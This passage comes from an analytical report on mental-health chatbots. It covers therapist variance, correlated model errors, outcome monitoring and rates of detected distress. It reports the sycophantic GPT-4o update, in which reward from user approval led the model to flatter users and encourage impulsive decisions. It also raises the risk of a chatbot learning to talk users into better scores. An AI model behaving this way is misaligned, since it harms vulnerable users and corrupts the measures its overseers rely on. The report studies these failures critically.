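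share who deteriorate = Φ((−1.645 + 0.241) ÷ 0.971) = Φ(−1.447) = 7.4%,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value.

| If all 10 million clients saw a counsellor who is | Share who deteriorate | Number who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| two standard deviations better than average | 1.4% | 140,000 |
| one standard deviation better | 2.6% | 260,000 |
| average | 4.5% | 450,000 |
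| one standard deviation worse | 7.4% | 740,000 |
| two standard deviations worse | 11.5% | 1,150,000 |

(The average therapist has a rate below 5% because a bad therapist adds more cases than an equally good one prevents.)

With 200,000 therapists, the total would almost always fall within 2,000 of 500,000. With one counsellor picked at random from the same therapists, the 95% range runs from about 150,000 to 1.1 million, and there is a 58% chance of doing better than 5%. The expected number is 500,000 in both cases, so a client who doesn't know which counsellor she will get runs the same risk either way. But with a single counsellor, every client's risk depends on how good that one counsellor is.

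This matters even though it does not raise the expected number of people harmed. Mental health services could not cope with an unexpected 650,000 people in need of help, and clients would have nowhere else to go if the only counsellor turned out to be a bad one.

The uncertainty remains substantial with other estimates of the therapist effect. A counsellor two standard deviations worse than average would have a deterioration rate of 8.5% using the Dutch estimate of 2.1%, and 14.4% using the estimate of 10.1%.

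The example assumes that the bell curve holds among the clients who do worst, that a therapist effect for improvement also applies to deterioration, and that a counsellor has the same u with every client. But a chatbot could easily be good with mild depression and terrible with mania.

The most doubtful assumption is that an AI counsellor is like a random draw from human therapists. A developer can test a model on thousands of simulated clients and discard it if it does badly, which nobody can do with a trainee therapist. But even a poor therapist gets tired, has colleagues and has known other people all her life. None of this is true of a language model, which may fail in ways that no therapist would. Nobody has measured how much chatbots differ in the share of clients who deteriorate, so the true spread could be narrower or wider than the table's. The calculation is meant to show how sharing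 a counsellor creates uncertainty, not to forecast outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies keep changing their chatbots, and an update can give every client a new u on the same day. The best-documented case is the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version tended to feed their doubts and anger and to encourage impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

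OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this effect was widespread.

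Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had reacted well. User approval was a poor test for this fault, because the model had become too good at winning approval.

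OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If one user in a hundred discussed an emotional problem, as assumed earlier, the faulty version could have reached up to five million of these people. Nobody measured what happened to them. Most would have had only a few conversations with it, so the average harm was probably small, but some may have cut off a relative or left a job because it encouraged them to.

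A whole profession adopts and abandons a harmful practice far more slowly than an AI company does. Debriefing spread from the 1980s, and Cochrane reviewers did not call for an end to its compulsory use until 2002. OpenAI was able to reverse its mistake in five days because the flattery was obvious and many users complained. A change that raised the deterioration rate from 5% to 6% would be far harder to notice. A later section covers how to detect one.

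### Whether several chatbots would spread the risk

People can choose between chatbots from several companies, but the companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models may make the same mistakes. The chatbots' faults would then cancel out less than therapists' faults do.

Statisticians can express this as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If N advisers are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

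effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

In an experiment reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of a language model made forecasts whose errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies gave only as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies were hardly more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors were between 0.74 and 0.82. By the same calculation, the three models together gave as much information as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could affect these correlations, and forecasting is very different from counselling.

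A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Competition may therefore give less protection against shared errors as models improve, although better models also make fewer errors.

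Random guessing is a fairly weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models appear to agree too much can depend heavily on the baseline. Still, the studies establish that asking three chatbots is very different from asking three unrelated advisers.

A client most needs at least one of the available counsellors to be able to help her. Suppose three chatbots each fail 5% of clients, and anyone not helped by one tries the next. If their failures are independent, all three will fail 0.05³ of clients, or 1,250 people in 10 million. If they fail exactly the same people, 500,000 will go without help.

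*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined where commercial systems fall between these extremes, comparing products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that recognise spoken commands, emotions in faces, or the sentiment of a text. The share of cases that all three competing systems got wrong was often about half the error rate of the best one. At that ratio, the three chatbots would leave about 250,000 people without help. The analogy is only rough, but in the tests with simulated clients in an earlier section, most of the chatbots similarly gave their worst replies to clients with psychosis or mania, so someone with mania might gain little by switching.

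Improvements also tended to miss the people who most needed them. When one company's system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on cases that the other two systems also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases where it could have improved. If chatbots develop the same way, each company will mostly fix problems for clients whom a rival could already have helped.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that sharing training data reliably made AI systems fail the same individuals more often. Building systems on a shared base model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developer adapted the model. Two purpose-built chatbots based on the same language model could therefore fail different people.

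### The dispute over algorithmic monoculture

Much of this research comes from a debate about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker would be alone. Its main example is firms competing for the same job applicants. Counselling clients don't compete for good advice, so the result does not carry over directly to them.

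Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies to the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm would shut some people out of every job. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. If every firm's algorithm prefers Anna to Ben, Anna still takes only one job, and the next firm may hire Ben.

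This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't work for counselling, because the number of people who can get better isn't fixed. If every chatbot misunderstands Ben, no other client gets help as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that using different algorithms would help more applicants if each firm hired everyone above a certain score, and counselling is much more like that case.

They take more seriously the objection that monoculture can stop people from discovering what works. In one of their simulations, people choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, and each picks whichever has the better record so far. If everyone shares the same record, a few unlucky results can lead them all to abandon the better option for good. If groups keep separate records, at least one group will probably stick with the better option long enough to find out how good it is. Over 1,000 choices,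 the results were more likely to identify the better option when there were more groups.

Psychotherapy has benefited from this kind of variety. Aaron Beck trained as a psychoanalyst, but in the 1960s he began to treat depression by examining patients' thoughts directly, and his method became one of the main sources of CBT. A single counsellor that had learned from the approved practice of the 1950s might never have tried it. Hedden and Raghavan add that online companies often experiment on purpose, and that one system that combines everyone's information can do at least as well as many separate ones. A chatbot company could test more methods on more people than Beck could, but it would decide whether to test them for lasting benefit or for the next day's usage.

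### Whether personalisation breaks up the shared error

Chatbots increasingly adapt to each user, so a model with 10 million clients could be seen as 10 million slightly different counsellors. If their faults were unrelated, the faults would cancel out.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested how much difference personalisation makes. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept no information between conversations, the second received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

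Participants with the personalised versions clearly noticed the personalisation, but most of the changes over the five days were similar in every group. People felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice, whether or not it remembered them. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than personalisation, though the study had no group without a chatbot to confirm this.

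Personalisation did make some difference:

- After the first conversation, people with either personalised version were less inclined to follow the advice than people with the ordinary one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed, mainly for the version with a profile.
- People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed personal details at a faster-growing rate, but did not describe their conversations as more intimate.
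- People with the ordinary version or the one with memories became less comfortable about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a profile did not show this drop with friends and experts.

The early reluctance to follow advice cannot have come from the memories, because the version with memories had nothing to remember yet in the first conversation. It differed from the ordinary version only in its instructions on how to personalise replies. If the difference in reluctance was not due to chance, a few lines of text shared by a whole group changed how that group responded.

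Personalised replies can also differ in content and still contain the same error. The sycophantic chatbot gave the two women opposite advice about the wedding because of the same tendency to agree. Personalisation adds a term to the earlier model for how the chatbot treats each client differently, but it doesn't remove the u they all share unless it corrects the shared fault, for example by making the chatbot more cautious with someone who has had episodes of mania.

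The study measured attitudes and what people revealed, but not symptoms. It lasted five days, and the researchers set the topics and told the chatbot not to guess at anything participants had not told it. Months of conversation with a system that draws conclusions about a user could have quite different effects.

### Human therapists make shared mistakes too

The comparison with 200,000 independent therapists flatters the human profession. Recovered-memory therapy showed how widely therapists can share a mistake. A more realistic model would be

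y = μ + s + u + e,

where s is the effect of whatever the whole profession gets wrong or right. Hiring more therapists does nothing to average it out. In the study by Toups and colleagues, dermatologists who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs agreed in their successes and failures even more than the AI models did. The models had their own problem, since they failed or succeeded together more often on darker skin, while the dermatologists' agreement was about the same for all skin tones.

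The uncertainty from a single AI counsellor differs in degree from that from human therapists. Therapists share theories, but each applies them in her own way, and a sceptical one can ignore the latest fashion. The users of one model are all exposed to the same theory, wording and blind spots, and they all get a new version on the same date.

A shared AI counsellor is much easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to trace if all the decisions come from one algorithm. But a correction helps only if someone notices the fault and the new version doesn't have a worse one. A correction also comes too late for people who have already acted on bad advice. And if the company makes changes only in response to complaints, it will tend to leave in place any faults that users enjoy.

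### When scale itself raises the rate of harm

*Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, by a study group of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, calls AI that treats patients directly the most scalable innovation in the field and potentially the most failure-prone. Its scalability need not be what makes it failure-prone. Many of the dangers in earlier sections come from automation, regardless of the number of clients, and a chatbot with fifty users could give endless reassurance too.

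Scale can raise the rate of harm only if a client's risk depends on how many other people use the same counsellor. This could happen if the chatbot replaces the people who would have corrected it. Suppose a man's chatbot persuades him that his brother has always exploited him. He asks a friend what she thinks, but she asks the same chatbot and passes on its answer, which he takes for a second opinion. This rarely happens when few people use the chatbot, but it could happen often when almost everyone does, and a bad reply that a friend would once have laughed at may go unchallenged.

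Dependence could spread in a similar way. If a woman's friends take their troubles to a chatbot, they may stop calling her, and she then has fewer people to call herself. Health services may also cut back on human counselling because a cheap alternative exists. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in all groups became more accepting of seeking friendship and care from chatbots. If attitudes change like this across society, people may feel less need to keep up friendships and human counselling.

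Scale can also lower the rate of harm. A company with millions of clients can afford more testing than one with a thousand, and rare problems show up sooner. No study has compared the same chatbot at different levels of use in a community, so we do not know which effects are stronger. There is no good evidence that scale always raises the rate of harm, though it could under specific conditions.

Scale matters for value imposition even if the rate stays the same and each client changes only a little. Different therapists push their clients in partly different directions, so much of their influence cancels out across a population, though not all of it, since many therapists share the emphasis on self-expression that Bergin criticised. One model's influence may all go the same way. In the experiment described earlier, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by one percentage point, which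 would hardly matter to any individual. Among 10 million people, it would mean a net 100,000 changing sides.

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and they are least certain where they concern the rate.

| Harm | Does a shared counsellor make the total less predictable? | Does scale itself raise the rate? | Overall response to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | Yes, strongly: a bad update or a blind spot affects all clients at once | Probably not in general, though it could where friends repeat the chatbot's advice | Moderate |
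| Dependence | Yes, moderately: one company's design choices affect every user, and all users lose a withdrawn model together | Plausibly, if friends and services become harder to reach as more people use chatbots | Moderate, and possibly strong in the long run |
| Value imposition | Yes, strongly: small influences add up instead of cancelling out | Plausibly, if second opinions come from the same model | Strong, even when the effect on each client is small |

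## Monitoring each client's progress

A counsellor can adjust the treatment only if she notices that a client is getting worse, and therapists rarely notice this. The main remedy is routine outcome monitoring, in which clients regularly fill in a short questionnaire during treatment and their therapists see the results.

### What therapists miss

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues asked 40 therapists to predict, after every session for three weeks, whether the client would end treatment worse off than at the start. Half the therapists were trainees, and the others had about ten years' experience. All knew that about 8% of clients typically deteriorate. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) reports that 40 of the 550 clients had deteriorated by the end. The therapists had predicted this for three clients and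 were right about one, whose therapist was a trainee.

A statistical method that compared clients' questionnaire scores with the usual progress of similar clients did far better. By the third session it had picked out 85% of those who would deteriorate. (By the end of treatment it had found all of them, or 36 of the 40 in Lambert's later account, but by then a client who has deteriorated has a bad score by definition.)

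The therapists' optimism was understandable given how rare deterioration is. A therapist who always predicts that the client will be fine is right 93% of the time, but fails to identify any of the 7% who get worse.

Therapists also overlook decline that has already happened. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, searched the records of an American university counselling centre for clients whose scores had clearly worsened since their first session, then read the therapists' notes on the sessions with the worse scores. Therapists had recorded the decline in only 15 of 70 notes (21%). The researchers also checked the notes for 41 clients whose scores had worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next, on a scale where 14 points is a reliable change. Therapists had recorded the decline for 13 of them (32%). Some therapists may have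 noticed it and not written it down. Clients filled in a questionnaire before every session, but therapists often scored it only afterwards.

Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) asked American clinicians in private practice to rate their skill against others in their profession. The 129 who replied put themselves, on average, at the 80th percentile. A quarter chose the 90th or higher, and nobody chose below the 50th. Almost half said that none of their clients got worse. Only 26% of the clinicians contacted took part, and the better ones may have been more likely to reply. The respondents' average estimate of how many of their clients got worse was 3.7%, close to the median of 4% in the depression trials described earlier. Therapists may know roughly how often clients get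 worse without recognising which ones.

Lambert suggests other reasons. Clients often hide their negative reactions from the therapist. Asking about every part of a client's life would take up much of the session, and nobody can mentally compare one client's progress with that of hundreds of similar people.

### How monitoring works

Lambert's system is one of the most studied. Before each session, the client takes about five minutes to fill in the OQ-45, which has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and work over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. American outpatients average about 81, and people not in treatment average about 45.

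A program then compares the client's score with an expected recovery curve, which describes how similar clients usually progress. Researchers build the curve by fitting a line through the later scores of past clients who started with about the same score, then calculating how widely individuals vary around it. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested the English version, which draws a band that should contain 80% of similar clients at each session. About 10% should score above the band. If a client does, her scores are clearly worse than those of similar clients at the same point, so she is classed as "not on track" and her therapist sees a red signal.

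The signal doesn't show what is wrong, so in Lambert's system a client who is not on track answers 40 more questions about four possible obstacles: her relationship with the therapist (the alliance), her motivation, her support from other people, and recent events in her life. The therapist sees the worrying answers along with suggestions. For instance, if the client doubts that her therapist is glad to see her, he might greet her more warmly.

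Lambert reports that about a third of these clients have problems within the therapy, a third outside it, and a third in all four areas. But *Why do patients go off track?* found that motivation, life events and suicidal thoughts predicted which clients would go off track, while the alliance and social support did not. The extra questions are probably better for starting a conversation than for establishing the cause.

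### One client over six sessions

Suppose a woman starts therapy for depression with an OQ-45 score of 80. The expected scores below are invented, but they follow a common pattern: clients improve quickly at first and more slowly later. If similar clients' scores vary around the expected scores with a standard deviation of 10, the top of the 80% band is about 13 points (1.28 × 10) above the expected score.

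| Session | Expected score | Warning line | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | – | 80 | Starting point |
| 2 | 75 | 88 | 82 | On track |
| 3 | 71 | 84 | 87 | Not on track |
| 4 | 69 | 82 | 90 | Not on track |
| 5 | 67 | 80 | 83 | Not on track |
| 6 | 66 | 79 | 75 | On track |

At session 3 she is seven points worse than when she started, half of what would count as reliable deterioration, but similar clients have usually improved by nine points by then. She has been cheerful in the sessions, so her therapist is surprised. Her answers to the extra questions show that she likes him and wants to get better, but has nobody to confide in. Her sister, whom she used to see most days, moved abroad after the second session. The therapist had been working on her perfectionism at the office, but now they turn to the loss of her sister's company, and she gets back in touch with an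 old friend.

By session 6 she is back on track, but her five-point improvement since the start is too small to be reliable. Her score might have fallen even without the warning. She may have been getting used to her sister's absence, and people who score unusually badly one week tend to score better later. Only trials with a control group can show whether warnings help.

### What the trials found

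The most impressive results come from Lambert's own programme. *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, by Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, pooled six studies with 6,151 clients, most of them students at a university counselling centre. Among clients who were not on track, 20.1% deteriorated under usual care, compared with 5.5% when therapists received both the warning and the answers to the extra questions. The share with a good outcome was 22% under usual care and 56% with this feedback. Feedback made little difference to clients who were progressing well.

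These results are probably inflated. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, and only four of the six studies randomly assigned clients to feedback or usual care. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, point out that two studies with large effects had no control group of their own and used clients from earlier years for comparison.

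Delgadillo and colleagues ran a more demanding test with 2,233 clients in eight English NHS organisations. They randomly assigned 77 therapists to receive the warnings or to work as usual. Therapists in both groups could see charts of their clients' scores, so the trial tested what the curve and the warning add to the charts. Those who received the warnings also had a day's training, where they learned to discuss each warning with the client, give clients with warnings priority in supervision, make a plan, and use the chart to check whether it was working.

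Across the whole sample, 4.2% of clients deteriorated with feedback and 7.2% without it, or one fewer case for every 33 clients. Among clients who were not on track, those who received feedback ended treatment less depressed (by 0.23 standard deviations) and less anxious (by 0.19). They had also started about one point lower on the PHQ-9, which explains part of the difference in depression. The adjusted advantage was about 0.8 points on the 27-point scale. Feedback seems to have prevented some deterioration, but its effect on the typical client was slight.

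The system also gave many false alarms. It classed 58% of clients as not on track at some point, partly because it checked two questionnaires at every session, so each client had many chances to be flagged. In the control group, the same rule picked out 68 of the 76 clients who deteriorated, but also 542 who did not. This many false alarms is acceptable if a warning leads to a five-minute conversation with a therapist who is seeing the client anyway.

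Kendrick and colleagues (2016) were more sceptical in their Cochrane review of common mental health problems, and rated the quality of the trials as generally low. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports the review's overall effect as 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.16. The review did find a small benefit for clients who were not on track.

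| Synthesis | Studies | Clients | Effect on all clients | Effect on clients not on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimokawa and colleagues (2010) | 6 | 6,151 | Not reported | 0.53 |
| Cochrane review (2016) | 12 | 3,696 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| de Jong and colleagues (2021) | 58 | 21,699 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The 2021 synthesis, the most comprehensive, found that slightly fewer clients dropped out with feedback (20.9% against 24.5%). Slightly fewer also deteriorated (4.6% against 5.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. For clients who were not on track, the benefit depended heavily on what therapists received. The effect size was 0.04 when therapists saw only raw scores, 0.12 with a recovery curve, and 0.36 when they also had tools for finding the cause. The last figure may be somewhat inflated, because many of the studies behind it come from Lambert's programme or use his system, but it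 makes sense that a warning helps more when therapists also get some idea of what to do.

Feedback also had a larger measured effect when researchers used the same questionnaire that therapists were watching (0.19) than when they used a separate one (0.08). Clients may get better at answering a questionnaire that they discuss every week, or may want to show their therapist progress. The true average effect is therefore probably close to 0.1. But monitoring takes a few minutes per session, so even a small benefit can be worth having.

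### Why the results vary

Many therapists in these trials hardly looked at the feedback. The 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues describes a trial in which a third of clinicians never opened a report, and a study in which therapists brought the data into only about a fifth of sessions. In a Dutch trial from 2012, about half the therapists used the feedback, and only their clients benefited. Therapists who use feedback may be more open to changing their approach, so forcing the others to read the reports might not help their clients as much.

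Therapists may also need to be told that a client is doing badly before they can respond. In another trial in the same review, therapists repeatedly estimated the chance that each client would improve. Those who received warnings and support tools had become less optimistic by the tenth session, although their clients were doing better than clients in the control group. Warnings without guidance may simply be demoralising. Some trials with severely ill clients found no benefit or possible harm, particularly for people with certain personality disorders.

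Feedback may help weaker therapists most. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* pools six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 clients. If the conclusion in its title is right, monitoring makes it matter less which therapist a client gets.

### What a chatbot could copy

A chatbot company could easily measure users' progress, though acting on the results would be harder. It could offer every user a short questionnaire at almost no cost and use the answers to build recovery curves for groups too small for any clinic to study, such as new mothers with OCD.

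Parts of such a system already exist in online treatment. The German service, for example, refers clients who deteriorate to more intensive care. *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* describes an algorithm that uses data from the first three weeks to predict who will get worse or fail to improve. The researchers trained it on 207 patients from an earlier study and set aside 54 to test it. At the study's overall non-response rate of 37%, only about 20 of those 54 would have failed to improve, which is too few to measure the algorithm's accuracy well. The trial recruited too few participants to show whether the warnings helped.

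A recovery curve needs a starting point, and the use of a general-purpose chatbot often has none. Someone might ask about a break-up in March, a recipe in April and insomnia in June. If the company uses her March score as the baseline, she will probably seem to have improved by June, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. The company could start a new episode when a user raises a problem after, say, two months without mentioning one. Any such rule is somewhat arbitrary, so the company should choose the rule before looking at the results.

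The curve can also miss a problem that affects every client, because being on track means only that a client is doing about as well as similar clients. If an update to the model slows everyone's recovery and the company fits its curve to recent users, the curve will shift too and nobody will look off track. To detect the slowdown, the company would need a curve fitted to people who used an earlier version or no chatbot at all.

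Many users will stop using the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people fill in a first questionnaire, and only 300 of them fill in another six weeks later. Twelve of the 300, or 4%, have deteriorated. If 10% of the 700 who left have also deteriorated, the true total is 82, or 8.2%, about twice the rate the company sees. A therapist can telephone a client who misses two appointments, but chatbot users don't have appointments. The company could send the questionnaire to people who stop, although some will have left because they feel better and won't want to hear from it.

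Users who stay may not answer honestly. People often find a chatbot less judgemental than a person, which could make them more candid. But someone who is fond of her chatbot may not want to give it a bad mark, and if high scores lead to restrictions or repeated advice to see a doctor, users will learn to give low ones. The developer must also avoid training the chatbot to lower the scores, because it could learn to talk users into more cheerful answers, much as training on approval can teach it to flatter them. A separate form outside the conversation would reduce this risk.

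Someone must also act on each warning. In the successful trials, a therapist already knew the client, could ask what had happened, and often had a supervisor to consult. If a chatbot with a million users in counselling flagged people at the English rate, it would flag about 577,000. Going by the English control group, about 64,000 of them would deteriorate. No company could have clinicians speak to all 577,000. A company could raise the threshold for a warning, but it would then miss more of the people who need help.

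The chatbot could respond to most warnings itself, for instance by asking about the four obstacles in Lambert's tool and changing its approach. This is worth testing, but the feedback trials can't show that it would work, because they tested warnings to human therapists. A chatbot may also be badly placed to correct a problem that its own agreeable replies have caused. (When to involve a person is a question for the section on safeguards.)

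### Why satisfaction and usage are poor substitutes

The ratings and usage figures that companies already collect are a poor substitute for symptom scores, because satisfied clients may still have deteriorated, as described earlier. Satisfaction does matter, since nobody wants counselling that feels cold or insulting. But if the same is true of chatbots, a company could compare two versions, find that 87% of users are satisfied with one and 85% with the other, and keep the first without learning that more of its users get worse.

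Conversation length is also a poor measure of progress. A long conversation may mean that a client is working through something difficult, or that she is repeatedly asking for reassurance. In the trial of the Limbic app, the extra time people spent on it brought no visible benefit.

Clients may also keep returning while they get worse, or stop because they have recovered. The satisfied client in the case study by Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues was in his fourth course of therapy with the same research programme when he deteriorated. By a company's usual measures, he would be an ideal customer. Of the two divorced women described earlier, the one who was coping well would appear in the company's figures as a user it was losing.

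## Detecting harm across a whole population of users

Session-by-session questionnaires can miss an update that slows everyone's recovery a little, and finding it requires comparisons between very large groups of people.

### How many people a study needs

The earlier rule of thumb, that no events among n people still allows a true rate of about 3 ÷ n, comes from a short calculation. Suppose 106 people use a chatbot, about as many as in the Therabot trial, and none of them has a particular adverse event. If the true rate of the event is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^106. To find the highest rate that would still produce it one time in 20, we solve

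(1 − p)^106 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/106) = 2.8%.

The trial therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%, or 28,000 people in every million users.

Studying deterioration also takes a comparison group, and the number of people required in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deterioration rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 5.5%,

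n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) ÷ 0.005² = about 31,200.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The table applies the formula to several harms and shows how many extra cases of each there would be among nine million people, the earlier guess at the number who discuss an emotional problem with ChatGPT in a week.

| Change in rate | People needed in each group | Extra cases among 9 million |
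|---|---|---|
| Deterioration rises from 5% to 10% | 430 | 450,000 |
| Deterioration rises from 5% to 6% | 8,100 | 90,000 |
| Deterioration rises from 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 | 45,000 |
| New psychotic disorders rise from 27 to 29.7 per 100,000 a year | 6.1 million | 240 a year |

The largest chatbot trial described earlier had 540 participants, so it would probably have missed all of these. A large platform could do much better. Suppose one invited user in ten fills in a first questionnaire, and three in ten of those fill in a second six weeks later. To end up with 62,400 people, the company would need to invite about 2.1 million, less than a quarter of the nine million.

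A huge sample makes chance errors small but does not reduce bias. Suppose 5% of users get worse with either of two versions, and 30% of users return the second questionnaire, except that 33% of those who get worse with the new version return it. The new version's deterioration rate will then appear to be 5.5%, and recruiting more people will narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 5%.

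### What OpenAI's estimates count

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
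| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and ran a detection system on real conversations. It called the results initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, partly because small differences in measurement can greatly affect estimates of something so rare. One person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI did not give the detection system's error rates.

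OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. That agreement doesn't show that the system identified the right users, and it is fairly modest, since two people deciding by coin toss would agree half the time.

Such figures count distress from any cause, so none of them is a rate of harm. In a 2022 US government survey, about 1.5% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. The figures could even get worse when the service improves. If a new version made people feel safer confiding in it, the share showing signs of suicidal planning would go up, and a colder version might lower that share by driving those people away.

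OpenAI published further updates on its mental health work in February and May 2026, without new estimates of this kind. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's October 2026 figures on teenagers, who used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average. Fewer than 2% of them used it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average gives little information about the minority who use it most, and neither figure measures how the teenagers were feeling.

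Anthropic has come somewhat closer to measuring harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. About 0.3% of the conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had actually adopted false beliefs, such as acting on them. The researchers consider this last figure an underestimate because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

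These ratings are an improvement because they cover what the chatbot wrote as well as the user's state. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show how many people would have formed the same beliefs anyway. Their check on the ratings was also lenient. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model could pass this test by rating a conversation severe when a person rated it moderate, and a few such errors could considerably change a rate as low as 0.076%.

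### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, in this case users who show signs of suicidal planning and users who do not. Its sensitivity is the share of the first group that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the second group that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 99%, and 0.15% of users show the signs. Among a million users, the results would be:

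| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Does not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about one in eight. The classifier rarely errs about any given user, but so many users lack the signs that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the users who have them. For even half the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be almost 99.9%.

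Applied to 900 million weekly users, this classifier would produce about ten million flags a week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. As with the warnings to therapists, false alarms matter less if the response is mild, such as a kind question.

False flags also distort estimates of how common distress is. A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

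true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate),

where the false-flag rate is 1 − specificity. In the example, (1.13% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives back the true 0.15%. But if the false-flag rate is really 1.1% and the company believes it is 1%, it will arrive at 0.26%. Comparisons between two versions of a chatbot are more reliable, because false flags affect both groups about equally, unless the new version changes how people write.

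The definition can matter even more than the errors. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by Ryan McBain and colleagues of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make public. The researchers found that 0.21% of the conversations were about mental health if they counted only those in which an identifiable person sought help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, if they counted any with mental health content.

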